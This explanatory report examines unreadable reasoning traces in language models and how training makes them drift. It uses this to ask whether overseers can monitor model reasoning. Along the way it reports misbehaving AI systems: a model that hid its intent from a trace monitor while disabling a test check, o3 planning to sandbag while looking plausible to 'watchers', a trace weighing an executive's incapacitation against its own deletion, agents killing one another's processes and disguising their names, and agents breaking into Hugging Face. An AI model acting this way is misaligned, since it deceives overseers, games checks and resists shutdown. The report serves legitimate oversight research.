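# Unreadable reasoning traces and non-human reasoning in language models

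## What is a reasoning trace, and what computation lies behind it?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. In a typical trace, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, finds a mistake and tries another approach. Users can read the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Marjanović and Patel (2025) studied these traces in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and found that the model repeatedly returns to versions of a problem it has already explored.

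Some reasoning traces drop most of their grammar, switch languages mid-sentence, or contain strings of words that make no sense to a reader, yet the model may still get the answer right. Training may have produced procedures that no person uses, or the model may be using familiar procedures and writing them in a form that is hard to read. To tell which, it helps to know what the model computes between one word and the next, and how much of that computation appears in the trace.

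### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The 2017 paper used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together; a current one may have 200,000. The model stores a list of numbers for each token and feeds these lists into a stack of layers. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 96 layers. In large models, each list can contain tens of thousands of numbers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The list at a given layer and token position is the model's activation there.

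Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For every token, it scores the tokens up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those positions according to the weights. A mask blocks anything later in the text. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the activation at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the activation instead of replacing it, so a layer near the top can still use what a layer near the bottom added, unless a layer in between has removed it.

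After the last layer, the model uses the activation at the last position to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" may get 97%, while the remaining 3% is spread over the other 199,999 tokens. A sampling procedure then draws one token. The whole process, from the first layer to the new token, is called a forward pass.

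The new token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing in the loop distinguishes a trace from an answer. The same network produces both, one token per pass.

### What a written token carries

Suppose a model with 80 layers has to multiply 37 by 48 as part of a longer calculation, and the product, 1,776, first appears in the output of layer 60 at some position. Later positions can read it through attention, but only from layer 61 onward, because each layer's attention reads the output of the layer before it. That leaves only 20 layers that can use the product. If the model writes "1776" into its trace, the number becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, and all 80 layers can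 use it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture a transformer with its layers stacked upwards and its token positions running from left to right. Inside the network, information can move up or to the right, but only a written token can carry it back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that the trace serves as working memory, and that any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. How long the chain must be depends on serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. The argument assumes an ordinary transformer and is weaker for designs with recurrent depth, which run the same layers several times in one pass. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report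 that OpenAI's Astra model has such a design.

Levy and colleagues offer an analogy in which you stand in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in, and in each interval you may read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results, probably in abbreviations that a visitor would mostly not understand, and you would do much of the arithmetic in your head.

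The analogy seems to conflict with attention, since later positions read earlier activations, some of which the software stores in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Levy and colleagues answer that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the text. This is correct, because with fixed weights the tokens so far determine every activation. But the bottleneck concerns computation as well as information. An activation near the top layer holds a result that took dozens of layers to compute, and the next pass can start from that result only if a token carries it.

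Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits, so a token can carry at most that much information. An activation of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each has a nominal capacity of 128,000 bits, more than 7,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives the same comparison for a smaller model, with about 15 bits per token and 40,960 per activation, a roughly 2,700-fold difference.

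Both figures are upper limits. A token that the model was 90% certain to write carries only about 0.15 bits, because a reader who could see the probabilities would probably have guessed it. But about 7,300 tokens together match the nominal capacity of that one activation, and long traces do run to thousands of tokens.

The 128,000-bit figure is much more misleading than the other, because much of the fine detail in a 16-bit number may make no difference to anything the network does later. For this reason, *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) counts only the reliable bits in each number. If each number had, for illustration, one reliable bit, the activation would hold 8,000 bits, still about 450 times as many as a token.

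The activation also serves many purposes at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the activation has numbers, and about as many neurons above depend on it. They also saw hints that some components mostly delete old information to make room for new. The current line of reasoning therefore takes up at most part of the activation.

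A later step must also be able to use what an earlier step left. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on theorem proving, reports a small experiment in which a model that passed its intermediate state along as raw vectors scored between 0.01 and 0.06 beyond a depth of two. When the state went through discrete tokens, the best configuration scored 1.00 at every depth. The model using vectors made almost no use of its theoretical capacity at those greater depths, though one small experiment can't establish what better training would achieve.

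When an ordinary transformer commits to a word, it loses the chance to begin a fresh pass from the activations that produced it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, gives the example of an activation that represents several plausible next steps, or real doubt about which is right, and says that choosing one token discards the alternatives. That is slightly too strong for an ordinary transformer, because activations below the top layer stay available to the upper layers of later positions.

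### How models learn to write traces

Language models learn language in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a vast body of mostly human text. A pretrained model will often write out its steps when prompted to. Developers of reasoning models train this behavior further. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable, including those in the trace. DeepSeek made R1 by combining large-scale reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate chosen examples), according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025).

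The reward depends on the answer, whatever the trace contains. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to activations in this respect, since nobody grades it and training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded result. OpenAI deliberately leaves the trace ungraded. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *An Alien Mind* that if developers leave the reasoning process unsupervised, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. The same policy also gives the model no direct incentive to write ordinary English, a drawback relevant to odd traces.

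Most traces stay readable largely because a model that learned words from human text tends to go on using them as people do, which Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior". The sampling step probably helps too. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out that each forward pass ends by sampling a token, a step that cannot be differentiated, so no gradient flows back through the token into the pass that produced it. Training can therefore make existing tokens more or less likely, but it cannot create a token halfway between two words. This restricts how a trace can drift, though a token may still acquire a new use.

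### Readability, faithfulness and monitorability

Readability, which papers call legibility, is how well a person or another model can follow a trace. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0 to 4, based only on whether the text can be followed. A trace can score 4 even if it is confused or irrelevant to the answer, and a trace in fluent Chinese scores 0 if the question was in English. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer.

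Faithfulness is how closely a trace reflects what led the model to its answer. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can measure this directly, because that would require comparing the trace with a full account of the model's internal computation.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its trace. In practice, the observer is looking for misbehaviour and is often another model. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) used GPT-4o to read the traces of a reasoning model during its training on coding tasks and flag attempts to cheat the tests. GPT-4o caught far more attempts when it could read the trace than when it saw only the model's actions.

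An invented example shows that the three properties don't always occur together. A buyer asks a model to choose between a red car and a blue one, and mentions that her brother likes the red one. The model picks red. Suppose it would have picked blue if she hadn't mentioned her brother's preference.

- The trace reads: "The blue car has fewer miles, but the red one has new brakes. Red." This is perfectly readable and unfaithful. An observer who believes it will wrongly expect the model to switch to blue if the brakes turn out to be worn.
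- The trace reads: "bro red >> mi. fin red." Hardly anyone could follow this cold, yet it is faithful, and someone who has read fifty like it may well work out that the model defers to relatives.
- The model mentions brakes whenever it is about to defer to a relative, and at no other time. The sentence about brakes is as unfaithful as before, but an observer who knows the pattern can now predict the model's choices from it.

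OpenAI's experiments produced a trace that people could mostly read but that revealed little about what the model would do. The researchers had lowered the model's reward whenever a monitor flagged its trace. When a test failed, the model went through possible causes in choppy but understandable prose, then replaced the check in the test with a line that does nothing. The comparison model, which had no such penalty, wrote in its trace that it would skip all the tests, and did so.

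Monitorability also depends on how much of its reasoning a model puts into the trace. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely on trace monitoring less and less, partly because newer models have become much smarter even without verbalised reasoning.

### Three meanings of "non-human reasoning"

The claim that a model reasons in a non-human way can mean quite different things. A toy program from Levy and colleagues helps separate these meanings. It computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each term follows from all the earlier ones by the rule C_n = Σ C_i·C_{n−1−i}, with i running from 0 to n−1. The program reads the terms written so far, computes the next and appends it, as a language model appends tokens.

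**Strange words for ordinary steps.** Suppose the program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. The record is now 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This looks like nonsense to a mathematician, but the program's method has not changed.

**An unfamiliar method can produce ordinary words.** The program could get the same numbers in a different way, using the closed formula C_n = (2n)! / (n!·(n+1)!) or some trick that no mathematician has seen. The record would read 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 in every case, so nobody could tell from it which method the program used.

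**Reasoning that never becomes words.** If the program works out two terms at a time and writes only one of them, half of the terms never appear, even though the program computes them by the textbook rule.

Evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the others. A garbled trace shows strange wording, and the +10 program shows how little that implies about method. If researchers found an alien way of doing arithmetic inside a model that writes impeccable English, they would learn nothing about the computation that produces garbled text. Hidden steps are not evidence of an alien method either. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, cites findings that activations can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the trace has fully spelled out the reasoning. Some of the computation therefore happens before the trace states it, but that computation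 could be entirely familiar.

Existing terms for hidden reasoning do not always indicate what method a model is using. The LessWrong post *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* divides hidden reasoning into encoded reasoning, hidden parallel steps, and neuralese, where a model passes information along as vectors instead of words. These categories describe how the reasoning is hidden from a reader, and in any of them the model could be using a method taught in school.

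The three claims also call for different experiments. Researchers can test whether strange words stand for ordinary steps by looking for a translation, or by altering the words and seeing whether the answer changes. Testing a claim about the model's method requires examining its activations, because the text is the same whichever method the model uses. The obvious test for reasoning that never becomes words is to remove the trace and see what the model can still do.

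## What do unreadable traces look like, and which models write them?

Some odd traces are just terse, and a patient reader can fill in the missing words. Others contain passages that nobody has been able to interpret. Published examples include clipped grammar, mixed languages, apparent nonsense, ordinary words used with private meanings, repeated words and rows of dots. Several of these often appear in the same trace, and a word that is meaningful in one line can seem meaningless in the next.

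### Shorthand and mixed languages

*The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong forum post, tested DeepSeek V3.2, a model whose full traces anyone can read, on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model started in nearly complete sentences, but later in the trace it dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names ("Dog" became "Dg" and "Fish" became "Fs"). In a rough count, forms of "to be" grew rarer as a trace went on, and punctuation with no space after it grew more common.

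Shortening "Dog" to "Dg" increases it from one token to two. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 when the author spelled the words out in full. The author concludes that the model is imitating people's rough notes. The token counts fit that conclusion, since dropping letters saves effort for someone writing with a pen but not for a model that writes in tokens.

OpenAI's models write shorthand too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In one scenario, Kyle, an executive who is about to delete the model, is in mortal danger. A trace from it contains the line "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops". The line leaves out words, but it is easy to understand that the deletion may not happen if Kyle is incapacitated.

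DeepSeek V3.2 also drops the occasional Chinese word into an English trace, although its developers slightly reduced the reward for traces that mixed languages. (R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model, mixed languages as well.) The inserted words mostly make sense in context, such as 至少, which means "at least". *The unintelligibility is ours* also discusses a trace containing 也不知到, a meaningless misspelling of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, so a person who types Chinese by its sound can easily pick the wrong one. Models don't type, so the model presumably learned the error from human text.

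OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the report published with that coding model, has the clearest figures on mixed languages. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo reports that the foreign words often replaced English ones coherently. A reader who knows the languages would therefore lose little in those passages. Apollo also found that foreign words were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. A count by script misses switches into languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as German or Spanish.

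### Ordinary words in private senses

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a trace in which OpenAI's o3 plans to do badly at a task. It contains the line "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." The "watchers" are whoever may be checking on the model. The sentence is readable, though a person would more likely have written "reviewers" or "the developers".

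In March 2026 Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published a study of such words on OpenAI's alignment blog. They compared checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in its training. The checkpoints came from capabilities training, the reinforcement learning meant to make o3 better at solving problems, and predate any safety training. Early checkpoints rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later ones used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the story of the task, such as a grader or a monitor. For example, "scoreboard" increasingly meant whatever was going to score the model, rather than a scoreboard in a game. This gradual change in what the model uses a word to mean is called semantic drift.

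Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to identify these words. Someone skimming for nonsense would miss "aggregator", and a program that looks for rare words might too.

METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five alignment tests they examined closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Participants in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours* cite a peak rate for the word of 0.35 per 1,000 reasoning tokens, or one in about 2,900. An overseer who took the word literally would be wrong about whom the model thought it was dealing with.

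The same traces have idiosyncratic grammar. "Myself" replaces "I", as in "Myself want to pass". In another line, running code "is parted of conversation", where "parted" evidently replaces "part". But that substitution doesn't help explain "But overshadow parted illusions", a phrase from a trace quoted in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the LessWrong version of the same study. The rest of that line is understandable English about how a typical model would score. A participant in the discussion compares turning such a trace into one coherent story to reading tea leaves, since the model may be moving among many possibilities without settling on any.

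### Loops, dots and random-looking strings

Repetition is the most conspicuous oddity. In one o3 trace that 1a3orn quotes, the model writes "vantage illusions parted" and then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another, the model circles through "they escalate—they vantage", writes "Ok I'm going insane", proposes to step back, and resumes comprehensible reasoning about how to answer. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* describes a trace that repeats one 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. These loops don't necessarily ruin the attempt, because the model can leave them and carry on with the task.

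"Marinade" appears in traces from both o3 and GPT-5. METR saw it many times while evaluating GPT-5 and could not establish what it meant.

METR's GPT-5 transcripts also contain rows of dots. According to a commenter on 1a3orn's post, nearly every block had exactly 16. Model vocabularies commonly include long runs of punctuation as single tokens, so each block may be one token, and its regular length may not be a sign of a code. METR cut some of the dots for brevity, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the number of blocks meant anything.

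The hardest text to interpret is made of real words with no discernible syntax. A standard example from o3 is "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In some of METR's GPT-5 excerpts, stray quotation marks appear where a word should be. Random-looking text is not confined to OpenAI's models, since Meta's researchers mention gibberish that appeared while they were training a coding model.

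### How often o3 used its odd words

The excerpts people share could be rare accidents, chosen because they are striking. The best evidence on how often unreadable traces occur comes from a study that OpenAI and Apollo published in September 2025. As OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains, the researchers were testing for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. This required reading the models' hidden reasoning, so OpenAI gave Apollo rate-limited access to raw traces from o3 and o4-mini during the project.

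The researchers compared how often words occurred in o3's traces and in web text from around 2017, which predates the spread of model-written text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the traces. If the word occurred once in every two million words on the web, a rate 60,000 times as high would be about one word in 33.

One trace that repeats "overshadow" two hundred times raises this average as much as two hundred traces that each use it once. The average therefore shows that the odd vocabulary isn't negligible, but not what share of o3's traces a person would struggle to read.

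o3 used the unusual words more often on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on the alignment tests, which give a model an opportunity to deceive someone. A model has little to hide when answering a chemistry question, so the words don't depend on it being in a situation where it might want to conceal its reasoning.

The researchers also found that the unusual words were almost absent at first and became much more common over capabilities training. The long loops seem to have developed partly separately, since one of them later wrote that o3 looked much less repetitive before its safety training.

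These counts settled an argument over whether the weird words are rare. *The unintelligibility is ours* had suggested that perhaps one trace in a thousand was as weird as the published ones. After another participant pointed to the rates for "overshadow" and "Redwood", the post's author conceded that the weird words are "very common", but maintained that the published excerpts are still a selection. One of the study's authors replied that the paper almost always paired its chosen examples with randomly selected ones. The counts describe the vocabulary well but give little sense of what a typical trace looks like.

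### OpenAI's later models

GPT-5 shares enough of o3's vocabulary, including "illusions" and "marinade", that several people in these discussions suspect the models have a common origin. METR found the same kind of language in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One trace about whether to skip a check on some programs includes the line "some may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". Crates are packages of code in the programming language Rust, and "code illusions" probably means code that looks valid but isn't, though METR doesn't give a firm translation. METR had limited evidence that such language was less common in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than in GPT-5, but it had read 81 transcripts from two checkpoints and warned against confident conclusions from so few.

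Public evidence on GPT-5.2 is even more limited. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* found two of its traces at the end of a research paper. Neither contained o3's special words, but their style still resembled o3's. The later GPT-5.3-Codex showed a sharp increase in non-Latin text. So the record doesn't show OpenAI's traces becoming steadily cleaner or stranger, and some oddities may become less common while others become more common.

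*What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports on OpenAI's September 2026 documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that its monitors would be less likely to catch undesirable behaviour from Astra's traces than from those of older models. Astra could also do more without writing a trace, and had more control over what its trace contained. These findings are about how easily Astra can be monitored, and are not evidence that its traces look odd.

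### Claude, Gemini and the open models

In October 2025, a researcher commenting on 1a3orn's post listed R1, Grok 4 and, to a lesser degree, Alibaba's QwQ among the models that write strange traces. He bet that Google's Gemini did too. As far as he knew, only Anthropic's models didn't write them.

That exception has weakened. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's thinking text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The difficulty is usually jargon or telegraphic writing, but in rare cases passages are "almost completely illegible".

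The most extreme example comes from training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and found illegible reasoning, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, during long attempts in a few training environments. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces the passage that Anthropic printed. The passage is about a card game and is mostly card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skulls, with phrases such as "J♦-THE-NEW-CANCER" and the German curse "verdammt".

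Parts of the trace are easy to decode. The game appears to be a form of solitaire in which the player can park cards in a few spare cells. The model writes "{6♠}+2", later "{6♠ 9♥}+1", and then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL". If the brackets list the parked cards and the number gives the cells still free, parked cards and free cells add up to three each time. When the eight of hearts next has to move, the model writes "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL" and adds two skulls. Here, at least, the text seems to record a familiar search through possible moves, with the dead ends marked. Other parts are much harder to follow, and decoding a few lines doesn't show that the whole trace means something.

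Anthropic also observed that the model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. Someone who saw only the replies would have little reason to suspect that the reasoning before them was written differently.

People disagree about the remaining models. One commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, who has read traces from many companies, considers o3 uniquely strange and finds Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi much closer to ordinary English. The post itself reports mostly human-style shorthand in hundreds of traces from open models. The researcher who listed R1 and Grok 4 disagrees, and his readability scores for 14 models, discussed later, are more systematic than anyone's impressions. There is little evidence about Gemini because Google now shows users a summary instead of the trace.

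### Language between agents

Models also write to one another. Groups of agents (models that take actions over many steps, often with tools) can develop vocabulary that outsiders don't know. Their messages aren't reasoning traces, but they raise the same question of whether odd wording hides anything unfamiliar.

In September 2026 the *Guardian* reported on a study by Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes the set-up. Emergence placed eighty agents in eight simulated worlds for sixteen days. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, from companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the eighth mixed them. The agents held jobs, earned a currency, voted and built up reputations. They soon adopted expressions that nobody had given them:

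- "Cold read" meant a check by someone with no stake in the result. It appeared 1,472 times in the mixed world.
- "Clean null", among agents running on OpenAI's model, meant a verified absence of any signal, which counted as evidence in its own right.
- "Name-first", among the Claude agents, meant attaching one's name to a claim and so taking responsibility for it.
- "The ledger remembers" was a warning that the record of one's conduct would last. Agents used it more than 5,000 times.

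A reader who knows the expressions can also interpret odder sentences. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". According to the Czech news channel ČT24, the researchers took this to mean that three independent reviewers had checked a paper and made it more accurate. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding an asset, so the sentence may describe regulating the economy by charging people for hoarding and keeping a shared memory of who did what.

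SmarterArticles calls this compression, which is a fair description of "cold read". But the sentence about cold hands is longer than "three independent reviewers improved the paper", so saving words can't be the whole explanation. It reads more like slang or metaphor. Tony Thorne, a slang specialist at King's College London, heard it that way too, and compared the agents' language to *Finnegans Wake*.

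Human reviewers reportedly could not follow about 55% of the Gemini agents' messages in the first days, about 50% of those from OpenAI's model, over 40% of Claude's and about 20% of DeepSeek's. Qwen and Mistral agents remained broadly readable. ČT24 adds that the conversations became harder to understand the longer the agents talked. These percentages are hard to interpret, because a new employee might also fail to follow half the messages in an office at first, and fewer after a week. Emergence's two write-ups have not been peer reviewed, and as of late September it had not released the full transcripts, so other researchers could not yet repeat the analysis.

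Vocabulary like this can spread through what agents read and remember, without any change to the models themselves. In a 2017 Facebook experiment, the unusual language came from training instead. Researchers let two negotiating agents learn from each other without rewarding grammatical English, and the agents' messages turned into repetitive strings that still scored well. The o3 case is more like the Facebook experiment, since o3's vocabulary changed from checkpoint to checkpoint.

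Agents occasionally choose obscure wording on purpose. Anthropic describes a faulty test in which several Mythos 5 agents accidentally shared a workspace and began shutting down one another's processes. Some tried to protect themselves by giving their processes misleading names, and some decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary", based on a mistaken assumption.

The best-known messages between agents come from July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents set up their own discussion boards and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ČT24 reports that the agents sometimes wrote to each other in ordinary English and sometimes in strings of abbreviations and characters that people found practically indecipherable. Its description is secondhand and includes no examples, so readers can't tell from it whether the strings were technical shorthand, a shared code or noise.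 The agents' private reasoning was evidently more useful, since Eadicicco reports that METR examined roughly 1,300 raw traces and that they were key to its investigation. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, described unintelligible traces as a danger still to come.

### What outsiders get to see

Nearly everything known about the traces of closed models comes from material that somebody selected. OpenAI lets most users see only a summary of the reasoning. Apollo's access to o3 was rate-limited and ended with the project. METR worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the public version of its GPT-5 report leaves out some longer extracts from reasoning traces, among other things.

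This selection could mislead readers in either direction. Researchers tend to print the strangest passages, which makes odd text look more common than it is. But companies control access to traces and may withhold those that would reveal how they train their models, including some stranger than anything published. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can generate a thousand traces and read them all. However, the most extreme published text comes from o3 and Mythos 5, whose raw traces the public can't sample.

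## Why would training make traces drift from ordinary language?

o3's private vocabulary grew while OpenAI was training the model to get answers right. That training rewarded neither plain English nor strange English, so it isn't obvious why the wording changed at all. The explanation starts with how a reward for the final answer affects the individual words that came before it.

### How a correct answer rewards every word in the trace

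DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage A_i measures how it did compared with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then makes every token in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Every token gets the same advantage, whether it was part of the step that solved the problem, part of a wrong turn that the model later corrected, or irrelevant.

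Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right four times. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Suppose also that the word "marinade" appears in three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones. Its advantages sum to 3 − 1 = +2, so training makes the model slightly more likely to write "marinade".

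That was luck. There are 70 ways to pick which four of the eight attempts contain the word. In 36 of them, the word appears in two correct and two wrong attempts, and the pushes cancel. In 17 it appears in more correct attempts than wrong ones, and in the other 17 it appears in more wrong ones, by the same amounts. An irrelevant word therefore gets no push on average. Over thousands of questions, its frequency should drift up and down without tending to rise.

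But a word's probability can still drift far, particularly on hard problems. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, while each failure gets about −0.38. A stray word in the successful attempt is therefore pushed up seven times as hard as a single failure would push it down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The average push is still zero, but one lucky success changes the word's probability more.

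GRPO also compares whole attempts, not the steps within them. Once the model has found the key to a problem and will almost certainly succeed, whatever it writes next will get a positive advantage, whether "so" or "marinade". With enough samples, the effects would cancel out, because making one word more likely makes the other less likely. With few samples, "marinade" may happen to come up more often in the early rounds and become more likely. The model then writes "so" less often, which leaves fewer chances for training to raise its probability again. Similarly, in a small animal population, a mutation that neither helps nor harms can spread to every member by chance.

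The way training accounts for length can also contribute. *DeepSeekMath* divides the update for each attempt by the number of tokens in it. If the model pads a wrong attempt from 1,000 tokens to 2,000, the penalty per token is halved, even if the padding is nonsense. Correct attempts get a larger reward per token when they are shorter, so for them the incentive is to be brief. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative training objective, mentions earlier work that found a bias towards longer responses in GRPO and proposed a correction.

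GRPO normally limits drift by penalizing the model for straying from a reference copy of itself, and one commenter on 1a3orn's post on strange traces considers this a reason to doubt that language would drift at random. For R1-Zero, though, the penalty was weak. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The reference therefore changed about 25 times over 10,400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model could drift but not how far it could eventually drift.

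### How far could it drift?

There is apparently no limit in principle. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P_HL(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here π is the model, x is a question and P_HL is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write. The KL divergence D_KL is large when the model gives very low probability to things people would say. Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning puts no upper bound on the divergence, because the reward depends only on the answer. Supervised fine-tuning does bound it, because the model always imitates one fixed set of examples.

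The first of these results is about what training permits. It covers every possible sequence of models whose reward never falls, including sequences that no real training run would produce, so it doesn't show that drift is likely.

More worryingly, they claim in their third theorem that for any limit on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't keep traces readable without giving up some performance. As I read the mathematics, this doesn't follow for traces, because the definition of drift also counts answers.

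Suppose people get a certain question wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes traces exactly like theirs but gets it wrong 0.1% of the time. Cutting the model's error rate to 0.01% adds about 0.23 to its measured language drift, and each further tenfold cut adds about the same amount. If the model were never wrong, its measured language drift would be infinite, even though its traces were still in ordinary English.

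Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, a typical human trace followed by the right answer must mean something other than it appears to. That is a fair point about typical traces, but a model could also write like the few people who get the problem right, and by this definition it would have drifted far from how people write.

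Their experiments are more informative about causes. They report that models drift more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when the task requires behaviour that training can't simply draw out of the original model. In one example, a small Llama model trained on grade-school maths confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Separate runs from the same starting model and data also produced models with different language habits. If these results hold for larger models, drift should depend on how much new behaviour a model has to learn.

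### Six explanations for the odd words

Credit assignment explains how odd words could spread, but not whether they are useful. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, which can operate together.

The best-known explanation is that models develop a better language for solving problems. A word like "watchers" takes on a slightly different sense, other words change too, and eventually the model has an efficient language that people can't read. If so, removing the odd words should greatly hurt performance, and their frequencies should follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, a pattern in human languages where a few words are very common and most are rare. One commenter adds that even ordinary synonyms could carry hidden information, since choosing one of eight words such as "firm", "robust" and "sound" to describe a plan conveys three bits. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model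 would have little reason to use them for a second code.

In natural drift, a model's language changes without becoming more efficient, although the traces look the same as if it had. People isolated on an island for four centuries would probably also end up speaking differently but no more efficiently. If natural drift explains the odd language in traces, a developer could penalise that language without reducing performance.

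Other explanations don't treat the odd text as language. It may be a spandrel, a by-product that training reinforced because it happened to accompany good reasoning. If so, removing it should do little or no harm to performance. Or the text may help by putting distance between the model and a line of thought that isn't working, which 1a3orn calls context refresh. In that case it should come in large chunks, and removing it should hurt performance somewhat. Models with access to tools should also produce less of it, since a tool call already interrupts a repetitive pattern.

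1a3orn doubts that models are deliberately hiding their reasoning, because it's hard to see how they would learn to do so if nobody trains on the content of the trace. If they were hiding it, we would also expect stranger writing on alignment tests than on science questions, but o3's writing was stranger on the science questions.

The last possibility is that a model has learned several routines that work well separately but interfere with each other, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. This should happen mostly on unusual questions, such as those that combine two difficult topics, and it shouldn't make odd words much more common during training. o3's odd words did become much more common during training, so interference can't be the main cause there.

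These causes could also follow one another. 1a3orn suggests that a string of words might begin as a spandrel, persist because it breaks up bad patterns, and only later become part of the reasoning. If so, the same experiment could give different results on earlier and later checkpoints.

### What happened when developers left the wording alone

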